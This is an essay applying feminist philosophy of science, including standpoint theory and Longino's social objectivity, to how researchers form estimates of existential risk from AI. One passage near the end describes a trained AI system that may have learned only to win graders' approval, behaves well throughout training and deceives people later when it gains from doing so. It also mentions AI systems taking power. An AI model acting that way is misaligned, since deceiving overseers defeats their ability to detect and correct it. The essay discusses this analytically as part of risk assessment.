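# Feminist philosophy of science and the formation of beliefs about existential risk from AI

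## How AI risk estimates are made and what feminist philosophers of science ask

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A fairly small community of researchers studies whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk, and its members often estimate the probability that an AI catastrophe will happen by some date. Most of these researchers are men, most are white, and many share a philosophical outlook and a set of funders. Feminist philosophers of science have argued for decades that the make-up of a research community affects what its members come to believe. If that holds here, the published risk estimates may be skewed for reasons that have little to do with AI.

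### Estimating a risk with no past cases

Estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction have to come from judgement, because there are no past cases to count, as an insurer can count house fires. People have organised that judgement in several ways.

The most explicit way to estimate AI risk is to break the catastrophe into a chain of conditions and give each one a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for a scenario in which AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The probabilities are multiplied to give the total, so small differences of opinion about each step can change it a lot. In an invented example, six conditions at 70% each give about 12%, while six at 50% give less than 2%. Carlsmith's own total had risen above 10% by May 2022, a year after the report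 came out, and he asked readers to hold all the numbers lightly. Splitting the argument into many steps may bias the result, but using only a few hides how many things have to happen together. A catastrophe could also arrive by a route that the chain leaves out, so the product is strictly a lower bound.

There is a further difficulty, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". Then

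P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

and the calculation supplies only the first factor, P(X | A). Suppose it comes out at one in a billion, but one argument in a thousand of this kind contains a serious flaw. The second half of the sum may then swamp the first, and its size depends on how likely the disaster is if the argument fails, which the expert has not calculated. The same goes for AI, for high estimates as well as low ones. Much of the answer rests on background assumptions, meaning beliefs, often unstated, that a person needs in order to treat some fact as evidence for a hypothesis.

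Surveys draw on the judgement of more people. Katja Grace led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), gathered answers from 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with a minority of high answers pulling the mean up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when organisers put a slightly reworded version to the audience of a public event at Harvard. The gap is not very surprising, since that audience had chosen to come and answered more than two years later,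 but it does show that a survey's results depend partly on who answers.

Risk analysts also use more formal procedures, such as expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probabilities from experts and combining them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that few experts know both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. Forecasting tournaments bring in superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The largest such tournament on existential risk took place in 2022, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adopts its results as the gold standard for the danger of biological catastrophe.

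Then there is deference, which is probably how most people with an opinion came by their number. Individual estimates circulate widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists them from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%; all four are computer scientists. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure of about 10% by 2100 turns up in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where economists look for values to put into a model of growth. ("P(doom)" is slang for a risk estimate.)

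Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI language models the 2023 survey question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating published opinion. People also repeat published opinion, so ten people who give the same estimate from one source do not supply ten pieces of evidence.

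### Who makes the estimates and who listens

Much of this work comes from the researchers, funders, forecasters and forum writers who work on existential risk from AI, whom the following sections call the AI existential-risk community. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The machine-learning researchers who answer the big surveys are a different and much larger group, and most of them do not work on existential risk.

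AI risk has begun to get attention from governments and companies, partly because of who has warned about it. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both in support of a treaty. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) note that the field's leaders have growing influence with policymakers, and that a field's boundaries help determine whom the public and politicians treat as an expert. An error in the estimates could therefore affect laws and budgets.

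### What feminist philosophy of science is

Feminist philosophers of science study how gender influences, and ought to influence, the way people produce and justify knowledge. Their central concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, is situated knowledge, the thesis that what people can readily know depends partly on their social position. A mild form of this thesis is uncontroversial, since mechanics are better placed than drivers to know what is wrong with a car. Feminist philosophers add that gender, race and class can matter in a similar way for some subjects, though they do not claim this about arithmetic.

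Early critics accused the field of replacing objectivity and rigour with wishful thinking. Bueter (2024), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, answers that it grew out of case studies in which scholars showed that stereotypes about the sexes had led scientists into error. Bias here means a tendency to err in one direction, as when a badly set scale adds two kilos to everyone's weight. Unlike random error, it does not average out with more data.

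### How primatologists changed their minds about females

In the best-documented of these cases, primatologists described savanna baboons for about two decades as living under a central hierarchy of males, who formed alliances to keep their rank and so won access to females. In their accounts, females looked after infants and had almost no influence on the group. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who spent years studying langur monkeys in India, notes that this arrangement closely resembled American universities and corporations of the time. Hrdy (1990), in *Raising Darwin's Consciousness*, adds that researchers treated the hamadryas baboon, whose males herd females by nipping their necks, as typical of primates, though it is nearly unique among some 175 species.

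The theory behind this picture came from the geneticist Angus Bateman, who in 1948 bred small groups of fruit flies in glass containers and counted each fly's offspring. Over 64 experiments, 21% of the males but only 4% of the females left no offspring, and the most successful male had nearly three times as many as the most successful female. Bateman inferred that a male always gains by mating again while a female gains little, and he extended this to almost all animals, including humans. In *Empathy, Polyandry, and the Myth of the Coy Female*, Hrdy (1986) describes how this made competition among females seem hardly worth studying, since females would differ little if each already bred near her limit.

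Baboon observers mostly wrote down whatever caught their eye, so they paid more attention to males, which are bigger and noisier than females and easier to tell apart. In 1974 the primatologist Jeanne Altmann criticised this practice and proposed focal sampling, in which the observer picks an animal in advance and records set kinds of behaviour for a fixed period, even if the behaviour is dull.

Researchers' picture of the baboon troop changed once they could recognise individual females and follow them for years. Females stay for life in the troop where they were born, while males move on every four or five years. Rank among females is stable and passes from mother to daughter, and families of females compete for food and space. Barbara Smuts found that a female keeps close to one or two particular males out of about eighteen, through pregnancy and nursing. These males matter to infants,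 who in their first week spend about a third of the daylight hours within five feet of an adult male. Hrdy's observations of langurs also challenged the mating theory. She watched females leave their troops to solicit strange males, sometimes when already pregnant, which Bateman's reasoning did not explain. Hrdy proposed that a male who has mated with a mother is more likely to tolerate or protect her infant. The biologist Robert Trivers, who had built on Bateman's work, at first dismissed Hrdy's idea but later told Discover, for *Maternal Instincts*, that it had "worn well".

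By 1984 women made up 36% of the American Society of Primatologists, far above their share of science in general, and Hrdy doubts that these changes coincided with their arrival by chance. But she does not attribute the changes to women's numbers alone. Some of the women who entered the field early, including Jane Goodall, had also described male-centred societies, and several men did pioneering work on relations between the sexes. Hrdy gives new sampling methods and longer studies much of the credit for the discovery of female hierarchies. The idea of the "coy" female, however, lasted even though reports of baboon and chimpanzee females mating with many males had been in print since the 1960s. For years primatologists paid little attention to why females did this. The feminist psychiatrist Mary Jane Sherfey, an outsider to the field, had asked as early as 1966, but biologists mostly ignored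 her, in Hrdy's view because of her ideology and her loose standards of evidence. Hrdy started asking as she came to sympathise with langur mothers whose infants were killed by incoming males, and as she slowly became aware of the power men held over women in her own life.

Evidence that anyone could check settled the dispute, and it partly supported the old view. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) pooled 253 studies of 121 species. Males won nearly all their contests with females in 17% of the 151 populations with usable counts, females won nearly all in 13%, and neither sex did in the other 70%. Yet in species that live in groups, females won only 18% of these contests on average. The earlier primatologists had exaggerated a real pattern into a law. Hrdy worried that colleagues would replace the old bias with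 a new one, and she rejected the proposal that scientists who cannot avoid bias should choose a politically correct one. She wanted many studies, by people of different backgrounds, and constant challenges to the current theory.

### Three approaches that have grown together

Philosophers drew different lessons from such cases, and in 1986 Sandra Harding sorted these philosophers into three groups. Feminist empiricists hold that evidence can correct bias if scientists organise their work well. Helen Longino, the best known of them, argues that objectivity comes from communities that criticise themselves from several perspectives. Standpoint theorists hold that members of subordinated groups who reflect together on their position can come to understand some things that dominant groups miss. Feminist postmodernists distrust any claim to speak for women as a group, and stress that every view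 is partial and open to dispute.

The three approaches have since converged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that social groups have no fixed nature that makes their members think alike, and that no group's perspective deserves automatic trust. The remaining claim, that some people are sometimes better placed to solve some problems, is more modest, and one can hope to test it.

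### Fairness, representation and accuracy

Complaints about a research community can concern three separate things, and people easily slide from one to another.

One concern of feminist philosophers of science is fairness, meaning whether people get an equal chance to join a field, be heard and receive credit. According to figures Bueter cites, women were more than half of Europe's students in 2018 but held only about 26% of full professorships. If discrimination explains part of that gap, that part is unjust whether or not the theories taught in those universities are true.

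Another question is whether the community's values represent those of the people its work affects. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about how much a society should spend on preventing extinction and how much on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should cover both.

The main subject here is accuracy, meaning whether the community's factual beliefs are true or, for a risk estimate, whether the number is too high or too low given the evidence. A community's openness and fairness do not determine whether it gets the facts right. The first women in primatology, for example, did not recognise the flaws in the male-centred model just by joining the field.

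Still, the three affect one another. Unfair exclusion may remove people who would have noticed a mistake. Values can affect the estimate itself. Anyone who estimates the chance of a "drastic loss of humanity's prospects" must first decide what counts as a loss, so two forecasters who expect the same future may report different risks.

Primatology is also a favourable case for the feminist argument because the research was about sex itself, so stereotypes about sex could easily influence it. Bueter concedes that theories in physics, chemistry and mathematics do not usually contain such stereotypes, and it is not obvious whether AI risk research is more like those fields or more like primatology. Critics of the baboon model could also check it by observing baboons, but no one can observe a series of AI catastrophes. A biased estimate of AI risk, or a mistaken accusation of bias, could therefore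 go uncorrected for a long time.

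## Standpoint theory: when social position helps a person know

Hrdy's awareness of men's power over women in her own life helped her ask new questions about langurs. Standpoint theorists try to explain how an experience like that can help a researcher, and with which subjects. They have revised their answer a good deal since the 1970s, but critics still often attack a version that few standpoint theorists now hold.

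### Three theses

Many philosophers now treat standpoint theory as what Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, calls a bundle of theses:

- Situated knowledge: social position partly determines what people can readily know, through the evidence they come across, the concepts they have for describing it and the questions they care about.
- Epistemic advantage: people in some marginalised positions are better placed than others to know about some particular subjects, especially how the society that marginalises them works.
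- Achievement: nobody has a standpoint automatically, because a standpoint is a critical understanding that a group reaches by reflecting together on its social position.

Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that many theorists conclude from these claims that at least some research should start from the lives of marginalised people. Not every standpoint theorist accepts the whole list.

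The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates situated knowledge with an example from Terri Elliot. One person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp.

The achievement thesis is easier to misread, since in everyday English a standpoint is just a point of view. Standpoint theorists call that a perspective, and everyone has one. Milanovich mentions people who work at night. They know things about a city that day workers don't, such as how few coffee shops are open at midnight, and they know much the same things in Seattle as in Kansas City. These night workers share a perspective, but they would have something more like a standpoint if they met, compared their experiences and worked out why the city's hours are what they are and who benefits from them.

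### Housework and what sociologists missed

Standpoint theory comes from Marx and his followers, who argued that factory workers are better placed than factory owners to see how owners exploit them. In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock extended the argument to women. Marxists had studied paid labour closely but largely overlooked the cooking, cleaning and child-rearing that keep paid workers going. Hartsock reasoned that women, who did most of this work, could see what people need and how badly the existing arrangements met those needs. People also punished women who stepped outside their role, which gave women evidence that the role was socially enforced rather than fixed by nature. Men benefited from the arrangement and had little reason to doubt that it was natural.

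Some early versions of the theory, including Hartsock's, also relied on a psychoanalytic account in which boys grow up to think in a detached, abstract way and girls in a caring, concrete way. Later theorists dropped this account, and the theory is better without it.

In 1974, Dorothy Smith applied the same reasoning to her own discipline, sociology. She argued that sociologists had built their concepts out of men's lives, so a woman who became a sociologist used abstract categories at the university that barely covered the work she did at home. Smith called this a bifurcated (split) consciousness.

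The domestic work that Hundleby lists in *Thinking Outside-In* includes planning and cooking meals, shopping, keeping accounts, cleaning, teaching children, and looking after elderly people as well as healthy adults. Because someone does this work, other members of the household can go out to paid jobs, including jobs in sociology. Sociologists who studied employment without considering domestic work were therefore leaving out one of the things that make employment possible.

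A 1986 study of schooling by Smith and Alison Griffith shows more precisely what kind of error can follow. How well children do at school depends a great deal on adults at home, who teach them to read, feed them, send them to bed on time and help with homework. Mothers do much of this, and how much they can do varies with class. If a researcher compares two schools by recording only what happens inside them, and parents at one have more time to help, the researcher will credit that school's teachers with results that partly come from home. This is an ordinary missing-variable error. A mother's advantage is that she is more likely to point it out, after which any competent statistician, male or female, could correct it.

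The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the best-known account of why people between two social worlds may notice more. In 1986 she described Black women academics as "outsiders within". They know the university's customs from working there, but as Black women they remain partly outside it, so they can compare what academics assume about Black women with what they know themselves. More generally, subordinated people have to learn how the dominant group thinks to get by, while the dominant group doesn't have to learn about them. Under colonial rule in New Zealand, for example, Māori had to learn English, but the colonists did not have to learn Māori.

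Dominant groups may also receive misleading evidence. Collins writes about the stereotype of the "mammy", the Black servant devoted to her white employers. A servant knows whether she feels devoted, but her employers see only how she behaves. Tilton points out that people sometimes act out a stereotype because it is safer, so the employers' experience seems to confirm the stereotype. More experience of the same kind would only make them more confident in their false belief.

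But living in two worlds can wear people down. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned that they may keep the two worlds apart, or copy the dominant group so thoroughly that they lose what they could have contributed. This may partly explain why some of the first women in primatology described male-centred societies too.

### Objectivity without a view from nowhere

Two feminist theorists argued that people can be objective even if what they know depends on where they stand. One of them, Haraway (1988), wanted in *Situated Knowledges* to admit that all knowledge has a history and a location while still insisting on faithful accounts of a real world. She criticized what she called the "god trick", in which researchers write as though they saw everything from no place in particular, and thought they should take responsibility for the position they see from. She did not think the view from below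 was automatically a good one, and Hundleby quotes her warning that seeing from there is "neither easily learned nor unproblematic".

In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) proposed "strong objectivity", the demand that researchers examine their own social assumptions as critically as their data. The usual safeguards of science, such as having other people repeat an experiment, are good at catching the mistakes of one person or laboratory but bad at catching an assumption that everyone in the field shares, because the people who repeat the experiment share it too. Harding calls this incomplete standard "weak objectivity" in *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*. She proposes starting from the experiences of people whom the field has excluded, to get enough distance to see what its members take for granted.

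Harding claimed that research which starts from women's lives would give "less partial and distorted" accounts of men's lives as well as women's, and of society as a whole. The evidence for this large claim comes from individual cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which archaeologists alert to gender studied ancient nets, baskets and skeletons. Their work widened the evidence used in archaeology and led the field to re-examine some established hypotheses.

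Strong objectivity would require someone who estimates the risk from AI to check each probability in a chain of conditions and also to ask who chose the conditions, what those people have in common, and which of their assumptions none of them has had to defend. The answers might raise the estimate, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

### Do women share a standpoint?

Critics have long accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some fixed nature. They argue that a theorist can explain why women as a group have an advantage only by naming something that all women have and no men do.

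Biology is a poor basis for a shared standpoint, and standpoint theorists have mostly rejected it. Shared experience fails too, because experiences differ within a group. A white middle-class woman and the Black woman who cleans her house experience housework differently because one employs the other. In the 1980s feminists of colour objected that "the" women's standpoint usually meant the view of fairly privileged white women. Collins therefore wrote of a Black feminist standpoint, but Black women also differ in class, sexuality and disability, so the same objection applies. If theorists keep dividing groups, they end up with one standpoint for each person.

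Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, answer the charge of essentialism with the achievement thesis. A standpoint does not have to come from an experience that everyone in the group shares, because people can build it together out of different experiences. This is why many theorists prefer the term "feminist standpoint" to "women's standpoint". The reply deals with essentialism well enough, but it raises another problem. If the advantage comes from the work of reflection, someone has to judge whether a group has done that work, and the judge may be tempted to say yes only to people who agree with him.

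The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright suspects that in practice marginalised people count as having achieved a standpoint once they believe what academics in the humanities already believe. He would drop the achievement thesis and define a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority if all its affected members voted. Milanovich replies that such a vote would also reflect any false beliefs an unjust society has taught people about themselves, and that the theory's purpose was to correct those beliefs.

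Each of them is right about the weakness in the other's definition. Bright's definition lets one find out a group's standpoint by asking its members, but it gives little reason to think that the majority is correct. The classical definition gives more reason to expect insight, but it is hard to tell who has achieved a standpoint. Tilton concedes this difficulty and leaves the criteria for another time. The choice of definition matters for AI risk because a poll of women or of people in poorer countries would reveal a standpoint in Bright's sense but only a collection of perspectives in the classical sense.

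### The bias paradox

Helen Longino and Susan Hekman raised another objection from within feminist philosophy, that two of the three theses seem to conflict. If everyone's knowledge is partial and depends on their social position, the same is true of the judgement that one standpoint is better than another. A standpoint theorist who prefers the view of the marginalised must either claim to judge from no social position, which the situated knowledge thesis rules out, or admit to preferring one bias to another.

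The philosopher Kristina Rolin replied in 2006 that the paradox arises only if justifying a fair comparison requires basic beliefs that don't depend on anyone's social position. She rejects this requirement. She draws on the philosopher Michael Williams, who holds that every inquiry begins with default entitlements, beliefs that people may rely on without proof until somebody gives a good reason to doubt them. These beliefs are situated too, and a different inquiry might start from others, but they are enough to compare two views.

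In the schooling case, for example, a sociologist who ignores the home and a critic who starts from mothers' lives can both accept exam results and records of who helps with homework, then see which account fits this evidence better. If someone later objects that exams measure learning badly, the argument over that will rely on other claims that nobody has yet questioned, so neither step requires anyone to judge from outside all social positions.

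Rolin's reply seems right, but it means a standpoint theorist can't claim in advance that the marginalised view is better. That has to be shown by comparing the two views on evidence that both sides accept. The reply therefore helps most where the two sides accept a lot of the same evidence. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about what would count as evidence for it, and they have nothing like exam results to check their views against.

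### Does oppression itself give an advantage?

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that being oppressed can help people understand oppression, because they tend to have more experience of how it works and more reason to want to understand it. But Dror rejects the idea that living through oppression gives them knowledge that other people cannot acquire, except for knowledge of what the experience feels like.

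A tendency has exceptions. On Dror's view, a man who has spent years studying sexual harassment at work may understand it better than a woman who has met little of it and taken no interest. Position still tells us something when we know nothing else about two people. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* makes this point, noting that social position can stand in for experience or motivation that we have no means of observing. An employer who wanted to know whether an office was sexist would be sensible to ask the women in it first. (Jingyi Wu has modelled a further route to such an advantage, through a network in which one group ignores another's findings, and critics complain that the whole theory has too little evidence behind it.)

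Tilton takes on a stronger claim, that people in dominant positions face limits on what they can know about oppression which no effort will overcome. Few theorists defend this openly, but it follows from two things that some of them do say:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the matching standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint cannot understand some important matters.

Therefore people in dominant positions cannot understand those matters. The philosopher Kate Manne reasoned roughly this way when she limited a book about misogyny mostly to women like herself, because she thought she would inevitably handle the rest badly.

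Social position can make a mistake more likely without making it unavoidable, as the work of two white feminists in the 1970s shows. Susan Brownmiller argued in 1975 that rape is a means of political control, which was an important insight, but she repeated the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Angela Davis, who is Black, criticised her for it. Brownmiller's race probably helps to explain her mistake, but Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had exposed the same myth three years before Brownmiller's book came out.

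Tilton therefore rejects the first premise and holds that men can achieve a feminist standpoint. Marginalised people still have a head start, because they have evidence of how others enforce social roles, what people say about them conflicts with what they know of themselves, and they have an incentive to work out what is going on. Other people can catch up by listening, reading and arguing, but they need more effort to do so and have less reason to make it.

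If this is correct, critics cannot dismiss an estimate of AI risk merely because a white man made it. He also cannot excuse a blind spot by saying that people like him were bound to have it.

### Why the theory does not call for deference

In universities and activist groups, people often take standpoint theory to mean that they should defer to members of marginalised groups. Deferring here means accepting someone's judgement without weighing the reasons for it. Tilton and Toole think some deference is fine. Most of us believe what climate scientists tell us because we lack the time to become climate scientists, although in principle we could. Deference to marginalised people would have a stronger justification if other people could not discover the truth themselves, but Tilton argues that they can.

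Tilton and Toole discuss a case in which a non-binary person tells a colleague that signs with mermaids or aliens on gender-neutral bathrooms are harmful. Some philosophers hold that the colleague should accept this even if she hears no reasons. If she does, and the claim is true, she still cannot explain it to anyone else and will probably fail to notice a similar harm in a different setting. If she makes a habit of deferring, she never learns to judge such things herself and leaves all of that work to the people she defers to. Tilton and Toole recommend giving those people's testimony special weight on subjects where their experience is relevant. When someone says something surprising, the listener should ask why they think so and look into it, and will sometimes find that they are mistaken.

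The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to deference for a different reason. A journalist once offered him a story about Black people because she felt she was not the right person to tell it. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor. Berkowitz (2020), in *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, summarises his worry that asking people like him to speak for poor Black people does more to preserve an elite than to change anything. The people present to receive the deference have already been selected, and they are usually the best-off members of their group. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) adds his complaints that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people working for the same goal.

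The objection applies with some force to research on AI risk. Suppose a group of forecasters invites one woman from Nairobi, who took her doctorate at Oxford and has read the same papers they have. If they then adopt her estimate, they have only replaced one copied number with another. They may learn something by asking her which of their assumptions look odd to her, though perhaps less than they would from someone who had not studied at Oxford.

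### An event nobody has lived through

The examples so far have all concerned things that happen to people, such as housework, racism or sexism at work, but no one has lived through human extinction or an AI system taking power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete standpoint theory has to specify the subjects on which it claims an advantage and what in a person's position produces that advantage. It is not obvious what in a person's position could produce an advantage in judging existential risk from AI.

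One suggestion is that some peoples have already lived through something close to an existential catastrophe. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, argues that for many oppressed groups the apocalypse has already happened, and quotes the Indigenous political theorist Nick Estes, who calls Indigenous people "post-apocalyptic". Colonists destroyed whole societies, including their languages, laws and ways of getting food, and the survivors' descendants live in the aftermath. In a 2020 article, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury criticise white writers on the end of the world for treating the loss of their own kind of society as the loss of "the world", and for presenting the fears of well-off people in rich countries as the fears of humanity.

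Davidson adds that powerful people who predict an apocalypse tend to hide the choices they have. His examples include Silicon Valley billionaires who say the only way to survive nuclear war or misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is to escape to a bunker or a space colony. Yet these billionaires have a good deal of influence over whether such things happen.

Colonised peoples often lost control of their future over decades, through treaties, trade, disease and many separate decisions by a stronger party. A forecaster who knows that history well may be quicker to ask whether humans could lose control to AI slowly, with no single moment of disaster. A forecast built on a chain of conditions can leave out that route to catastrophe. The history might also lead the forecaster to treat the danger more as a series of decisions that people could make differently than as a natural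 hazard like an asteroid.

Mitchell and Chaudhury's own use of their sources is less persuasive. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking underground refuges with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could restart human society if a disaster killed everyone else. Mitchell and Chaudhury read this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of "whiteness". In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire such people with their consent and did not much care about their race. In the passage they quote, Hanson doesn't mention pay or consent, and "stock" is an unfortunate verb to use about people, but he doesn't propose slavery.

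They make a stronger point about how Hanson measures recovery. He describes survivors who work their way back from hunting to farming and then to industry, and not everyone would agree that recovery means moving in that direction. This point concerns values. It affects a risk estimate by changing what counts as a drastic loss, but it does not show that Hanson misjudged how likely a disaster is.

Past catastrophes also provide limited evidence about extinction, because everyone who can describe the destruction of a society belongs to a people that survived it. Their knowledge may be relevant to how humans could lose power, or live on after losing it, but no one would be left after extinction to have a perspective on it.

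Workers who train AI systems by labeling data and grading answers are a more direct case. Companies often hire them through contractors in poorer countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. They resemble Collins's outsiders within, since they help make the system but have little say over it. They are well placed to know whether graders have time to check an answer before approving it, whether the instructions reward answers that merely sound confident, and what happens when someone reports a problem. Managers may not hear about these things, because a worker who complains can lose the contract.

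That would be an advantage of perspective. Each worker sees a small share of the tasks and might reasonably assume that a bad practice was one supervisor's mistake. If workers from several companies compared notes, they could find out whether the practice was widespread and why the companies allowed it. The achievement thesis describes this kind of collective work.

However, much of the argument about AI catastrophe depends on how a trained system generalises, meaning how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Suppose that graders approve thousands of a system's answers. The system may have learned to do what people want, or it may have learned to do whatever wins approval. The two kinds of system could behave the same way throughout training and differ only later, when one of them could gain something by deceiving people. The graders see only the behaviour that the two share, and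 neither low pay, membership of a colonised people, wealth nor a senior job at an AI company helps a person tell them apart from that behaviour. To find out which kind a system is, researchers have to run experiments and examine the inside of the system, and people with the right training and access are best placed to do that.

Tilton would resist drawing this line too firmly, and refuses to say in advance where marginalisation will help, arguing that this is an empirical question and that ideology can influence people's thinking in unexpected ways. This caution is reasonable, since before the 1970s few primatologists would have guessed that ideas about men and women were affecting which baboons they watched. But anyone who claims that social position helps with a subject should be able to say how, and none of the three things Tilton lists (evidence, friction and incentive) seems to help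 a person much in understanding how a neural network generalises. An outsider may well ask a question that specialists have stopped asking, but answering it will still take experiments.

The theory therefore applies to some parts of a risk estimate but has not been shown to apply to others. It is most plausible for the parts about people: whether companies will release a system they have reason to distrust, whether they will listen to warnings, whether governments will step in, and who will bear the harm. These parts can change the total a good deal. In the invented chain of six conditions at 70% each, the total is about 12%. Suppose two of the six concern the conduct of companies and governments. If workers' testimony led a forecaster to raise both to 90%, the total would rise to about 19%, and if it led the forecaster to lower both to 50%, the total would fall to about 6%. Standpoint theory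 gives the forecaster a reason to seek out this testimony, but no way to predict whether it will support raising or lowering the estimate.

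## Objectivity as a property of communities

A researcher can work towards Harding's strong objectivity largely alone, but Helen Longino thinks objectivity requires a community. On her view, usually called social objectivity, a community is objective to the degree that it allows and answers criticism from different perspectives.

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that human judgement is fallible, so only open discussion can assure people that their beliefs are justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea that people need critics to this argument. Longino built the idea into an account of scientific evidence in 1990, and in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2001) she works out what follows for knowledge if scientific inquiry is social.

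### From evidence to assumptions

Her argument has four premises:

1. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions.
2. Background assumptions can carry social values.
3. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.
4. People who do not share the assumption are more likely to notice it and to ask for reasons.

Longino concludes that a community becomes more objective as it takes in and answers criticism from people with different assumptions.

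Her best-known example, which she worked on with Ruth Doell in 1983, is the question of how early humans came to use tools. Anthropologists have little evidence, mainly fossil bones and teeth, footprints and artefacts. For a long time they held that men developed tools to hunt big game. From the 1970s some proposed that women developed them to gather, prepare and store food, because pregnancy and feeding children put women under more nutritional stress. Nobody can tell from a sharpened stone alone who made it or what for. An anthropologist who assumes that men's activities drove human evolution will take the stone as evidence of hunting, while one who assumes that women's activities did may take it as evidence of preparing food.

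The same data can fit more than one theory, so scientists need something else to choose between them. Philosophers call this problem the underdetermination of theory by data. A failed prediction raises the same problem, since the fault may lie in the hypothesis, the instrument or the design of the study. Some writers have concluded that scientists choose on political grounds and that science is politics by other means. Longino takes the more moderate view that people can give good reasons for some background assumptions and not for others, although the data alone do not settle which.

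Suppose a company tests an AI system for a year and it never tries to deceive anyone. A forecaster who assumes that a deceptive system would eventually slip up will lower her risk estimate. Another, who assumes that such a system would behave well throughout the tests, will hardly change his.

The second premise concerns social values, such as ideas about how the sexes ought to live. Longino points out in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* that people worry about these values influencing scientists, but nobody worries about scientists who value truth, accuracy or honesty. Before the gathering theory appeared, few anthropologists noticed that the hunting theory depended on an assumption of this social sort. Bueter adds that the two camps also shared one, that early humans divided work between the sexes much as people now would expect. Archaeologists have since found women's skeletons in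 graves with hunting tools, which puts that assumption in doubt too.

Some philosophers, including Philip Kitcher and Susan Haack, would rather scientists suspend judgement when the data do not decide between two theories, until better data arrive. This may not be enough, because the new data need interpreting as well. The women in the graves may have been hunters, hunters' wives, or rare exceptions. Still, data can reduce disagreement a great deal. Years of records on individual baboons left much less room for argument about the role of females than the early observations had.

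Another way to keep social values out is to fill the gap with purely scientific criteria. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, agreement with other accepted theories, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Longino replies that these criteria can conflict, and that the choice among them can carry values too. Medical researchers, for instance, left women out of drug trials partly for simplicity, because hormonal changes would complicate the results, but many drugs turned out to need a different dose in women. Longino's rival list includes novelty, which favours theories that break with the consensus, though she does not want it to replace Kuhn's list everywhere. Requiring agreement with accepted theories makes sense if those theories are sound, but otherwise it protects a bias.

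### Four conditions for useful criticism

Longino sets four conditions for effective criticism within a community. A community can meet each one more or less fully, so objectivity comes in degrees.

An objective community needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals, conferences and peer review. Critics of mainstream economics had such a venue in 1995, when the leading *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published a paper in which the feminist economist Julie Nelson disputed the definition of economics as the study of rational choice.

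They had much less success in getting uptake. Uptake, in Longino's sense, requires a community to answer criticism rather than merely tolerate it, either by defending the belief under attack or by revising it. Over time, the community's beliefs must change in response to such exchanges. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, searched a citation database and found hardly any references to Nelson's paper in mainstream economics journals. Economists who held the opposite view had mostly stated it without giving counterarguments. Uptake also requires critics to take account of the replies they get. Longino faults creationists for failing to do so, as Hicks notes in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*.

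Critics and defenders also need publicly recognised standards, because without them neither side can show the other its mistakes. Jeanne Altmann's sampling rules probably gave primatologists such standards. A critic who thought observers had underrated females could point to the records, and her opponents could not easily dismiss them as a matter of taste.

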